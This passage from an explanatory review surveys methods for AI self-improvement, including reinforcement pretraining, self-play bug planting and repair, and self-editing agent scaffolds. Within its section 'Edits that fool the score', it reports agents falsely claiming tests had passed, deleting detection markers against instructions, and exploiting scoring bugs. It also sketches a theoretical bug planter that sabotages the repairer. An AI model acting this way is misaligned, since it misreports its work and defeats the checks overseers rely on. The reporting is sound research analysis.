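The baseline is already the best possible predictor of its own samples, so no thought could earn a positive reward on average, and the best thought would leave the baseline's predictions unchanged.

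### RLP with equal compute

Generating thoughts takes a lot of computation. Hatamizadeh and colleagues sampled 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens for each document and rewarded only one randomly chosen position. They estimate that RLP on 170 million tokens of text took as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion. They tested both methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with a collection of reasoning examples as the training text.

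| Training | Tokens of text | Average score in mathematics and science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2 |
| Next-token prediction | 170 million | 35.0 |
| Next-token prediction, equal compute | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4 |

With equal compute, RLP scored 5.3 points higher. Using RLP on 170 million tokens of web pages also raised the score to 42.1%, so it doesn't depend on text written to teach reasoning. The better-known 17% improvement over ordinary training is a relative gain (from 30.9% to 36.0%), and it compares models trained on the same amount of text, not with the same compute.

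The ordinary training may have changed the model too little for a fair comparison. It used a very low learning rate and batches of 6 million tokens, so it made only about 28 updates on 170 million tokens and about 1,000 on 6 billion. RLP made about 200 updates on its 170 million tokens. A baseline with a higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap. The compute estimate also counts each token in a rollout as one token of ordinary training, although RLP must also generate the thoughts it trains on.

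A larger reason for doubt is that RLP's lead shrank with post-training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that the gains compound. After the same fine-tuning and RL with verifiable rewards, the lead fell from 5.2 points to 2.6 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.5 to 2.8 for a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The models apparently learned much from RLP that they would have learned in post-training anyway.

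One candidate is the habit of reasoning at length before answering. When the researchers limited thoughts to 64 tokens during RLP, the small model scored 11.5%, down from 34.0% before any training. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored 42.2%. The lead of 2 or 3 points that remained after post-training is better evidence of a lasting benefit, although that comparison didn't match compute either.

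Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), which Dong and colleagues proposed earlier in 2025, also uses RL on ordinary text and has the model think before predicting. Its reward depends only on whether the prediction is right, and a second model first selects the tokens that are hard enough to be worth training on. In the 391 example, the rough estimate would usually earn nothing under RPT, while RLP gives it partial credit. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained the same small model with both methods and equal compute, and it averaged 42.9% with RLP and 35.7% with RPT. With equal amounts of text, the gap was only 1.7 points.

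### A stronger model as judge and editor

Another Meta team also uses ordinary documents but has a second model decide what counts as a good continuation. The method, from January 2026, is called Self-Improving Pretraining, and Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, describe it in a later version of their paper. For each passage there can be three kinds of candidate for the next 128 tokens:

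- the original text
- a version that a stronger, already post-trained model has rewritten, for example to make it safer
- up to 16 continuations by the model in training

The stronger model judges the candidates. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the best one more likely and the worst one less likely. Early on, the judge mostly prefers the original or the rewrite. As the model being trained improves, its own continuations win more often.

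The team applied this to a Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as judge and quality as the goal, the model's continuations beat the starting model's in 86.3% of comparisons, against 49.0% for a model that continued ordinary pretraining. But GPT-OSS-120B also judged these comparisons, so the model may partly have learned to write what that judge rates highly. The gain was much smaller on standard tests with fixed answers, where the model averaged 50.8%, compared with 46.8% for ordinary pretraining.

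Tan and colleagues also trained the model on its own continuations with no judge. They sampled one continuation per passage at a temperature of 1, without truncation, and applied the next-token loss. According to the zero result, the average update should be zero, but after 2,000 updates the model wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols. It won 2.0% of the quality comparisons and scored 29.5% on the standard tests, roughly what random guessing would give. Lee and Liang's unfiltered training had lowered scores by only a point or two, perhaps because they sampled once from a fixed model. Here each update used fresh samples from a model that earlier updates had damaged, so the noise could build up. The collapsed model also had the highest safety score, 99.5%, because meaningless text contains nothing harmful.

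When a judge chose among 16 of the model's own continuations, the model won 71.1% of the quality comparisons. The judge supplied information that unfiltered training lacked, so the model in Self-Improving Pretraining did not improve entirely on its own. The judges had 8 billion and 120 billion parameters, many times more than the model being trained, and had already been post-trained. To train the smaller judge to recognise quality, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter model write worse versions of real passages, so the original was known to be better.

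The team argues that the student isn't merely copying a larger model, because it beat the base version of Llama-3.1 8B in quality and safety. But the judge came from the instruction-tuned version, so the student could have beaten the base version by learning from the judge what post-training had added.

The name refers to a cycle in which each finished model helps to pretrain the next. The reported experiments cover one step of this cycle, with a teacher much larger than the student. A stronger test would start with a teacher the same size as the student, check whether the student surpasses it on tasks with known answers, and then use the student to teach the next model. If progress stopped after a few generations, the gains probably came from the first teacher's advantage.

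The later paper combines this approach with written thoughts. GPT-OSS-120B inserts thoughts into existing documents, and a student model first learns to imitate them. The student then writes its own thoughts and continuations, and earns a reward when the judge finds that a continuation matches the original. After the same RL on mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 38% on five reasoning tests with this preparation and 12% without it. The preparation included thoughts from a much stronger model, so the result doesn't show what the student could have learned from the documents alone.

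### The loss and the source of information

Developers can choose the form of the loss and the source of new information separately. The table shows both for the methods in this section and for Shafayat and colleagues' RL on majority votes.

| Method | Training signal | New information comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own continuations, no judge | Next-token loss | Nothing | Collapse |
| RL on majority votes | Reward | Nothing | Early gain, then collapse on hard problems |
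| Execution traces | Next-token loss | Running programs | Much better output prediction |
| RLP | Reward | Existing text | Better reasoning scores |
| Self-Improving Pretraining | Preference between candidates | A stronger model, existing text | Better quality and safety |

Adding a reward doesn't fix a training loop that has no outside information, and next-token prediction works well when part of the text is computer output, such as an execution trace. So the choice between next-token prediction and reinforcement learning doesn't determine whether a model can keep improving.

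The form of the loss still affects how much a model learns from the same information. Tan and colleagues tested this fairly directly in two runs where the judge chose between a rewrite and one continuation by the model. After training on the winner with the next-token loss, the model won 49.0% of the quality comparisons, no better than before. With DPO, which also makes the loser less likely, it won 60.2%.

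The source of information limits how far a model can improve. RLP can only teach a model to predict what its documents contain, and a judge can only pass on distinctions it can make. Running programs is less restrictive, because a computer can produce a correct trace for any new program the model writes. But the model learns from a trace only if it can't already predict it, so it needs a continuing supply of harder programs.

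## Self-play on real code: an agent that plants bugs and repairs them

A model can create its own harder problems by breaking software that already works. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026, first appeared in December 2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained one model both to plant bugs in real projects and to repair them. This is a form of self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go, or by setting itself problems. The researchers started from the Code World Model before its final RL stage.

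### Turning a working project into a repair task

The model starts with a copy of a project and the software needed to run it. Nobody tells it which tests exist or how to run them, so it has to find out using a command line and an editor.

Suppose the project is a calendar library. The model deletes code from two files: the rule that makes 1900 an ordinary year rather than a leap year, and the code that numbers the weeks. Several tests now fail, so the model hides the damage by deleting the tests for 1900 and for week numbers. In a new session, the same model gets the damaged project and the text of the deleted tests, and has to make all the tests pass.

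Before a bug can become a training problem, a computer runs a series of checks:

- Enough tests pass on the original project.
- The bug changes a minimum number of code files and causes a minimum number of passing tests to fail.
- Some of those failures disappear once the tests are weakened.
- Every changed file contributes to the bug. The computer restores one file at a time, and each time at least one failing test has to pass again.

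The calendar bug meets the last condition because restoring the first file makes the test for 1900 pass and restoring the second corrects the week numbers. A bug that passes these checks is real, and it can be repaired, since the original code passed the tests. But the checks don't measure whether a programmer would ever make such a mistake.

After each repair attempt, the computer puts the original test files back and runs them, so the model can't succeed by editing the tests. The project's version history is also removed, because the model could otherwise look up the missing code there. A repair earns +1 if every test passes and −1 if any fails.

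Failed repairs become new problems. If the model restores the leap-year rule but gets it wrong for the year 2000, its next task may be to repair that faulty version. These second-order bugs resemble the mistakes that programmers make while working, whereas restoring a deleted function only requires the model to write it again. Wei and colleagues stop at the second order because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

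### The reward for planting a bug

The planting reward depends on the solve rate $s$, the share of repair attempts that succeed, usually out of eight. For $s$ strictly between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r=1-1.8s$$

A bug that fails the checks earns −1, and a valid bug that the model always or never repairs earns −0.8.

| Solve rate $s$ | Planting reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
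| 0.9 | −0.62 |
| 1 | −0.80 |

The formula seems to favour bugs that are almost impossible to repair, but eight attempts can't distinguish these from bugs that are completely impossible. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected reward works out as

$$R(p)=1-1.8p-1.8(1-p)^8$$

A bug with a 5% chance of repair would earn a reward of 0.91 if $s$ were exactly 0.05, but all eight attempts fail 66% of the time, which brings the average down to −0.28. The expected reward is highest, at 0.37, when the chance of repair, $p$, is about 0.26, though the paper puts the best rate at around 0.2. Easier bugs raise the reward for repairing and lower the reward for planting, so as the model gets better at repairs, it has a reason to plant harder bugs.

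### Gains over training on human-written issues

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of 731 public problems meant to be closer to complex commercial software. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is around 2 points, so noise can't explain the gain there. Self-play used only tests, but the improvement carried over to these benchmarks, which describe problems in ordinary language. However, the starting model had already learned from agent sessions on real issues, so it didn't have to learn that format from scratch.

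Wei and colleagues also trained the starting model with ordinary RL on human-written issues and their tests, using the same projects and settings. Self-play stayed ahead on both benchmarks throughout training, which is better evidence than a small lead at one checkpoint. It did better possibly because it can create many different problems from each project, while the number of human-written issues is limited. The result suggests that people don't need to write the issues or choose the tests, but both methods still used projects and tests that people had written.

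Both benchmarks have known flaws. Their issues come from public projects, so a model may have seen the real fixes during pretraining, and training could partly help it recall them. The test suites can accept an incomplete repair or reject a valid one that behaves slightly differently from the original fix. SWE-bench users also reported that an agent could find information about the fix in a project's version history. These flaws should affect both training methods similarly, so they cast more doubt on the scores than on the comparison between them.

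### Fresh bugs matter more than the difficulty reward

Training the model only to plant bugs made it worse at solving issues. Training it only to repair bugs from earlier self-play runs was less effective than full self-play, even though the researchers had removed duplicates and bugs that the model never solved. They conclude that the problems need to change as the model does. But the repair-only model also got no practice at planting bugs, which involves exploring a project and working out what its tests cover. Training a repair-only model on a continuing supply of new bugs from a frozen planter would help separate the two effects.

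Including the solve rate in the planting reward barely improved the results over a reward of +1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any other. Wei and colleagues suggest that the solve rate, as a single noisy number, gives the model little information about what makes a bug hard.

The instructions for planting bugs had a clearer effect. A simple request for bugs produced trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and gave the weakest results. Asking the model to remove large pieces of code worked better. The best version also had the model undo past changes from the project's version history, many of which were bug fixes, so part of the improvement came from a record of real mistakes people had made.

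### Self-play with only a Python interpreter

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had already tried self-play without any outside collection of problems or projects. Their model invents short Python programs and inputs, and an interpreter runs them to find the outputs. The model then solves three kinds of problem:

- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that gives a certain output
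- write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs

The only example the researchers supplied was a function that returns its input unchanged. A new problem counts as valid if its program runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice. The reward for inventing a problem is $1-s$, where $s$ is the fraction of attempts in which the model solves it, or zero if the model always or never solves it.

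The table gives average scores on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Programming (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The models practised only on code but improved most in mathematics. They may have learned to reason more carefully in general, or self-play may have brought out mathematical ability they already had from pretraining. The second explanation fits the paper's finding that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.8% across the two subjects after self-play, almost the same as the 46.7% averaged by its ordinary instruction-tuned version.

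Zhao and colleagues also report beating the best earlier model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points, but their model started from the coding version of Qwen and the earlier one from the general version. Starting from the general version, self-play reached 46.8%, compared with 48.6% for RL on 57,000 human-written problems. It's still impressive that a model trained without human-written problems came so close.

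The 3-billion-parameter model levelled off on tasks like its training problems after about 200 steps, while the two larger coding models kept improving. Once again, training the model to invent better problems added little, since Qwen2.5-7B's average fell by just 1.4 points when the researchers trained it only to solve them. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) drops the training to invent problems and has a frozen model rewrite them, using the current solver's results to choose among the revisions.

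Wei and colleagues argue that this kind of self-play can't teach a model most of what real software contains. They say a person with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language, but not the knowledge in existing projects that doesn't follow from Python's rules. An interpreter can show what a tax program outputs, but not what the tax law says or how accountants use the program. The argument seems right about new knowledge, although a pretrained model already has much of this knowledge and could still learn to use it better. Nobody has tested the argument directly by training the same model with both methods and comparing the results on real issues.

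### Self-play with majority votes

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removes the interpreter. It trains two copies of a base model in alternating rounds. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, learns from majority votes on its own answers. The Challenger receives a higher reward for questions near the limit of the Solver's ability.

The *R-Zero* project page gives these scores after each round. The overall average combines mathematics with three tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

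| Model and test | Start (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, overall | 27.1 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, overall | 34.5 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 38.7 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, including 5.5 points of the smaller model's 6.5-point gain in mathematics. Its overall average fell slightly in the third round. Training the question writer, called the Challenger, helped here, unlike in the two code experiments. The smaller model reached 48.1% in mathematics after the first full round, but only 44.4% with an untrained Challenger.

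VentureBeat reports that the majority answer was correct 79% of the time in the first round and less often in later rounds, as the questions got harder. Shafayat and colleagues found the same weakness in RL on majority votes, and this loop makes it worse by selecting questions on which the Solver is uncertain.

*R-Diverse* reports that systems like R-Zero often lose their early gains as self-play continues, and attributes this to questions that look varied but repeat the same underlying patterns. For example, comparing questions only within a batch lets the Challenger return to old types in later rounds. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) addresses this decline by showing the Challenger a few human-written examples and training the Solver on problems of medium difficulty.

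### How a clever bug-planter can stop learning

Wei and colleagues show that, unlike a stronger opponent in chess, a cleverer bug planter doesn't necessarily force the repairer to improve, because it can earn a high reward from problems that teach the repairer nothing. It could add code that makes a program fail at random three times in four, and scramble the rest of the project so that nobody can find the change. The solve rate would then stay near 0.25 however good the repairer became. Requiring the same result on every run wouldn't prevent this, since the code could base its "random" choice on the exact text of the attempted repair.

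Even without deliberate sabotage, a planter can cause the same problem by relying on one kind of difficulty. If long multiplication is hard for the model, the planter can keep adding digits until the solve rate reaches its target. The model then practises multiplication indefinitely and learns little else. *R-Diverse* describes something similar happening in practice, while the deliberate sabotage is so far only theoretical.

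Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how far the planter's strategy can develop and drawing its problems from many real projects. This is an important concession for open-ended improvement, because pushing self-play further could stop progress here, whereas AlphaZero benefited from pushing it as far as possible.

*Survive or Collapse* also finds that the choice of problems matters more than the reward. When a strict filter controlled which problems entered training, self-play remained stable under every reward tested, even one based only on the model's agreement with itself. No reward kept it stable without the filter. This fits the bug-planting results, where the execution checks were essential and the solve-rate reward made almost no difference. However, a stable loop doesn't necessarily keep improving.

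### Adding a frozen teacher

A bug can pass every check and still be useless for training if the model never repairs it. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 63 planted bugs, with four repair attempts at each. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three, so only 13 bugs produced the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs to learn. A second model, Qwen3.6-35B, repaired 17 of the 47 unrepaired bugs at least once.

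They used this second model as a frozen teacher. When the student failed every attempt to repair a bug and the teacher succeeded on at least half of its attempts, the student trained on the teacher's repairs with the next-token loss. The student then tried the bugs again. If it now repaired a bug on some attempts but less often than the teacher, the bug went into a GRPO stage. A separate bug-planting model earned a reward for bugs that were useful in either stage.

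The student was Qwen3-Coder-30B, which had already been post-trained. The source material was 101 resolved issues from 92 projects, none of them in the test sets. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Pro, where the student started at 27.7%. Round 0 is a short warm-up on successful sessions from another strong model, Kimi K3.

| Method | Round 0 (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without a teacher | 28.2 | 28.6 | 29.1 |
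| Self-play with teacher demonstrations | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.9 |
| SWE-growth | 28.5 | 30.2 | 31.7 |

After the warm-up, unaided self-play added only 0.9 points in two rounds, less than the typical variation between repeated evaluations. SWE-growth added 3.2 points. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks not used in training, SWE-growth's score rose from 11.0% before the warm-up to 17.2%, compared with 13.1% for unaided self-play.

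In another experiment, the teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, solved slightly fewer SWE-bench Pro problems than the student, but the student still improved. On the 688 problems that all the models completed, the student went from solving 195 to solving 208, including 25 that neither original model had solved. Some of the 25 are probably luck, but the result suggests that a teacher can help by solving different problems from the student. Two models with different strengths might therefore teach each other, at least for a while.

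These results suggest that unaided self-play wastes many of its problems, especially when the training budget is small, but they don't show that it has reached its limit. Liang and colleagues generated about 98 million tokens over the whole experiment, while Wei and colleagues trained on roughly 2.5 billion and gained 7.8 points on the same benchmark without a teacher during self-play. The share of useless bugs also varied. The student failed all four attempts on 75% of bugs in one set but on 35% in a later set, where about half of the bugs gave mixed results.

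The size of SWE-growth's improvement also needs independent confirmation. The first round after the warm-up consisted of five fine-tuning updates and nine GRPO updates, all at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-8}$. So few small updates would normally change a model very little. The researchers evaluated each checkpoint three times, but that doesn't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

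### Where the loops level off

SWE-growth continued until scores on a separate development set stopped rising. With 101, 400 and 1,000 source issues, the student reached 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Ten times as many issues added 1.3 points, and the student remained below its teacher's 38.5%. With a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 51.2%, the student reached 31.1% after two rounds, slightly less than with the default teacher.

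Wei and colleagues stopped training after 150 steps, and their model improved steadily until then. When they tried to scale up the training, it became unstable and the model began to write gibberish. They don't know whether the settings, the long agent sessions or self-play itself caused this. Their experiment shows sustained improvement within one fairly short run, but not whether a second or third run would add as much.

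The loop also depends heavily on human work. Every first-order bug starts from code that people wrote, and that original code is one correct answer. The model can find other repairs, but the tests check whether a repair restores behaviour that the project already had. Variety among projects also seems to matter. Training on 23 projects from the two benchmarks, using versions that predated the test issues, did no better than training on a larger set of unrelated projects.

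Public code is plentiful, so the supply of bugs could last a long time. But bug repair is only part of programming. The model also sees the tests that define each repair, which could encourage it to write code that merely passes them. Wei and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they suggest hiding some tests in future. When they had the model describe its bugs in ordinary language, the descriptions became incoherent or nearly identical. To move beyond repairing existing projects, the model would have to propose new software, explain what it should do and write tests to check that it does.

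## Agents that rewrite their own code while the model stays fixed

Self-play on real projects changes a model's weights (its trained parameters). But a coding agent also includes an ordinary program, often called a scaffold, that assembles the prompts, runs the model's commands and controls when the agent stops. Developers can leave the weights alone and have the model edit the scaffold, then test the new version on a set of tasks and keep it if it scores well. This involves no gradient step, so any improvement comes from execution feedback and what the model had already learned in training.

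### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early version with GPT-4. They began with a short program, the improver, which takes a piece of code and a function that scores it. The improver asks GPT-4 for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can also be the input:

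$$I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\,I_{t-1},\,L)$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ is the language model, and $\hat u$ scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces on a practice task.

The practice task was a noisy variant of the parity task. A program sees strings of ten bits, each labelled by whether an unknown subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the true labels of new strings. GPT-4's prompt for rewriting the improver didn't include this task, so GPT-4 couldn't tailor the improver to it.

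Over five runs, the average score on new instances rose during the first three rounds. One of the better improvers, used unchanged on five other tasks, beat the original improver on all of them. The gains varied widely, with the score rising from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. GPT-4 had mostly added known search methods, such as keeping a shortlist of the best programs so far.

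With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell over successive rounds. Only three of 25 GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%, even though GPT-3.5 had started with a higher score than GPT-4 (65% against 61%). GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some of its edits replaced random strings in a program, which did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer improver. The procedure and scoring were the same for all three models, so whether scores rose or fell depended on the quality of the edits.

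### An archive of agents

STOP keeps only one improver, so a bad edit can spoil all the later rounds. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a machine that avoids this in theory, because it rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the change will help. Nobody knows how to find such proofs for a real coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a benchmark test and keeps old versions in an archive, so that a failed line of edits doesn't end the search.

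The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. Each round has four steps:

1. The search program picks a parent from the archive.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
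4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The strongest agents attempt another 140.

A new agent can join the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is its score as a fraction and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that scores 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the search favours the less explored agent. The starting agent, at 20%, would have a weight of 0.05 before it had any children. Every agent keeps some chance unless its score is perfect.

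After 80 rounds, each of which added one new agent, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in the test, up from 20.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, so testing probably made up most of the cost.

In a separate run, o3-mini attempted Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. A gap like this is likely whenever developers choose the best of many noisy scores, so the SWE-bench figure may also be somewhat inflated.

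### How much the self-editing contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the search with one part removed or changed. The scores below come from the subsets of tasks that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
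| Always edit the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The system gained 30 points on SWE-bench when agents edited their own code. When the starting agent wrote every edit, the system gained 19 points and levelled off early. Most of the improvement was therefore possible with a fixed model to propose changes, a test to rank the results and an archive to return to, even though the agent writing the edits never improved.

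The exact size of that contribution is uncertain. The full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version with a fixed editor, so the two weren't compared at equal spending. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point gap on that benchmark is unlikely to be luck. The researchers don't report repeated runs of the other versions.

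Many of the successful edits were practical. One let the agent replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Others had it make several attempts at a task and use another model call to choose the best. OpenHands, a scaffold designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same version of Claude, so the automatic search roughly matched what human engineers had already achieved with that model.

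The edited scaffold also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the starting scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one, although the search had not used that model. As with greedy decoding in the parity task, the score with the starting scaffold greatly understated what the model could do. The scaffold from the Polyglot run helped less, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence of general improvement, but such small gains suggest that many of the edits had compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

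### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent which solves more programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 in SICA, a similar system that builds on its best agent so far.

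Their alternative pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, a group they call a clade:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks passed in the clade of }a}{\text{tasks attempted in the clade of }a}$$

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants pass 60 of 180, while agent B passes 24 of 60 and its descendants pass 96 of 180. Pooling each agent's results with those of its descendants gives A 90 of 240 (37.5%) and B 120 of 240 (50%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B as the next parent, while a search based on the agents' own scores would favour A.

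This measure had a correlation of 0.778 with the best descendant's score, after the researchers removed the branch containing that descendant to avoid circularity. Part of the advantage is statistical, since a pooled score uses more tests and is less noisy. When they weighted every agent equally, regardless of how many tests its estimate was based on, the correlation on SWE-bench was 0.512, only slightly higher than SICA's 0.444.

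The practical gain was mostly in speed. Both systems were limited to 800 task attempts and started from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% in 517 processor-hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% in 1,231, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time and can drop a poor one early, so its results don't come from the new measure alone.

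In a longer run on all 500 tasks, a stronger starting agent with GPT-5-mini improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, it improved from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading human-built scaffold, solved one task fewer with the same model (39.6%), so this search also ended close to the best human designs.

### Edits that fool the score

A search over code edits can exploit a faulty scoring function even though no reward changes the model. In STOP, Zelikman and colleagues found programs with an "accuracy" of over 1,000%, because the programs returned their predictions in an array of an unexpected shape and the scoring function miscounted the correct ones. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce limits on the number of model calls, programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so the search selected them.

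In a clearer case, from the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues began searching for scaffolds that prevented this. Their scaffold added special markers to the record of each real tool call, and a hidden check looked for the same markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would mean that the model had imitated a tool call.

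One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two edits. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check found nothing even if the agent kept making false claims. Another agent scored 1.67 with changes that partly solved the problem. A search that ranks agents only by score would rank the first agent higher. The researchers saw more gaming when the agents could read the checking code, so hiding the check made this less common but didn't prevent it.

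### Faster training for the model behind the search

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better algorithms instead of a better version of itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, has a language model modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user typically provides. The language models are versions of Gemini, and AlphaEvolve improved part of the software for training Gemini.

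That program decides how to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the new version made this operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The system also found a rule for scheduling jobs in data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. These are the company's own figures, but they come from software that it put to use, whereas most self-improvement results come from benchmarks.

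The loop is real, since a model helped make the training of its own family faster, but the effect is small. If running the operation at 1.23 times its old speed saved 1% of training time, the operation must have taken up about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Ten separate savings of 1% would shorten training by less than 10%. Faster training also produces the same model sooner, not a better one, unless developers use the savings for a larger or longer run.

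A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether the savings are growing from one generation to the next.

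Both the search and the model matter to AlphaEvolve's results. According to Graphcore's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the technical report, the results got worse when the researchers repeatedly prompted the model with the first program instead of building on earlier successes, and when they used only small models. The search doesn't depend on Google's software, since *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

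People still define what counts as success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring so that the system would find valid solutions. The speed of a matrix multiplication is easier to measure, which is one reason the Gemini result was possible.

### What a fixed model can still change

An agent's performance can improve even when its model stays fixed. A scaffold can have the model make several attempts and use tests to pick a correct one, as Codex's developers did. If the model never fixes a certain bug in a single attempt, a scaffold could still help by splitting the work into smaller steps or running the code to find missing information. The agent could therefore solve more problems than the bare model does, even when the bare model gets many attempts.

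But the model has to propose each of these changes and carry out the resulting steps. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that an agent with a frozen model will eventually reach a ceiling, though new tools can widen the range of possible changes for some time before then. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but doesn't run it. It does report that 30 agents from one model family tended to fail together. There was at least one task that none of them solved, and a majority failed 23 of the 55 tasks. Adding more agents of the same kind therefore won't necessarily supply the missing ability.

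The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for keeping agents and choosing parents, but several newer systems make more of the process editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents as a successor whose agents can also edit the procedure that produces modifications. Live-SWE-agent, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines the code of a proposed change before any benchmark test. This could save money, but the paper acknowledges that inspection can't establish whether the agent has become more capable.

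Agents with more freedom to edit their own code still depend on a score. A benchmark of 500 repair tasks can't distinguish between two agents that solve all of them, and it doesn't measure skills outside those tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the tasks along with the agents. As in self-play, it would then be difficult to find new problems that are both solvable and useful.

### Training the next model on the results

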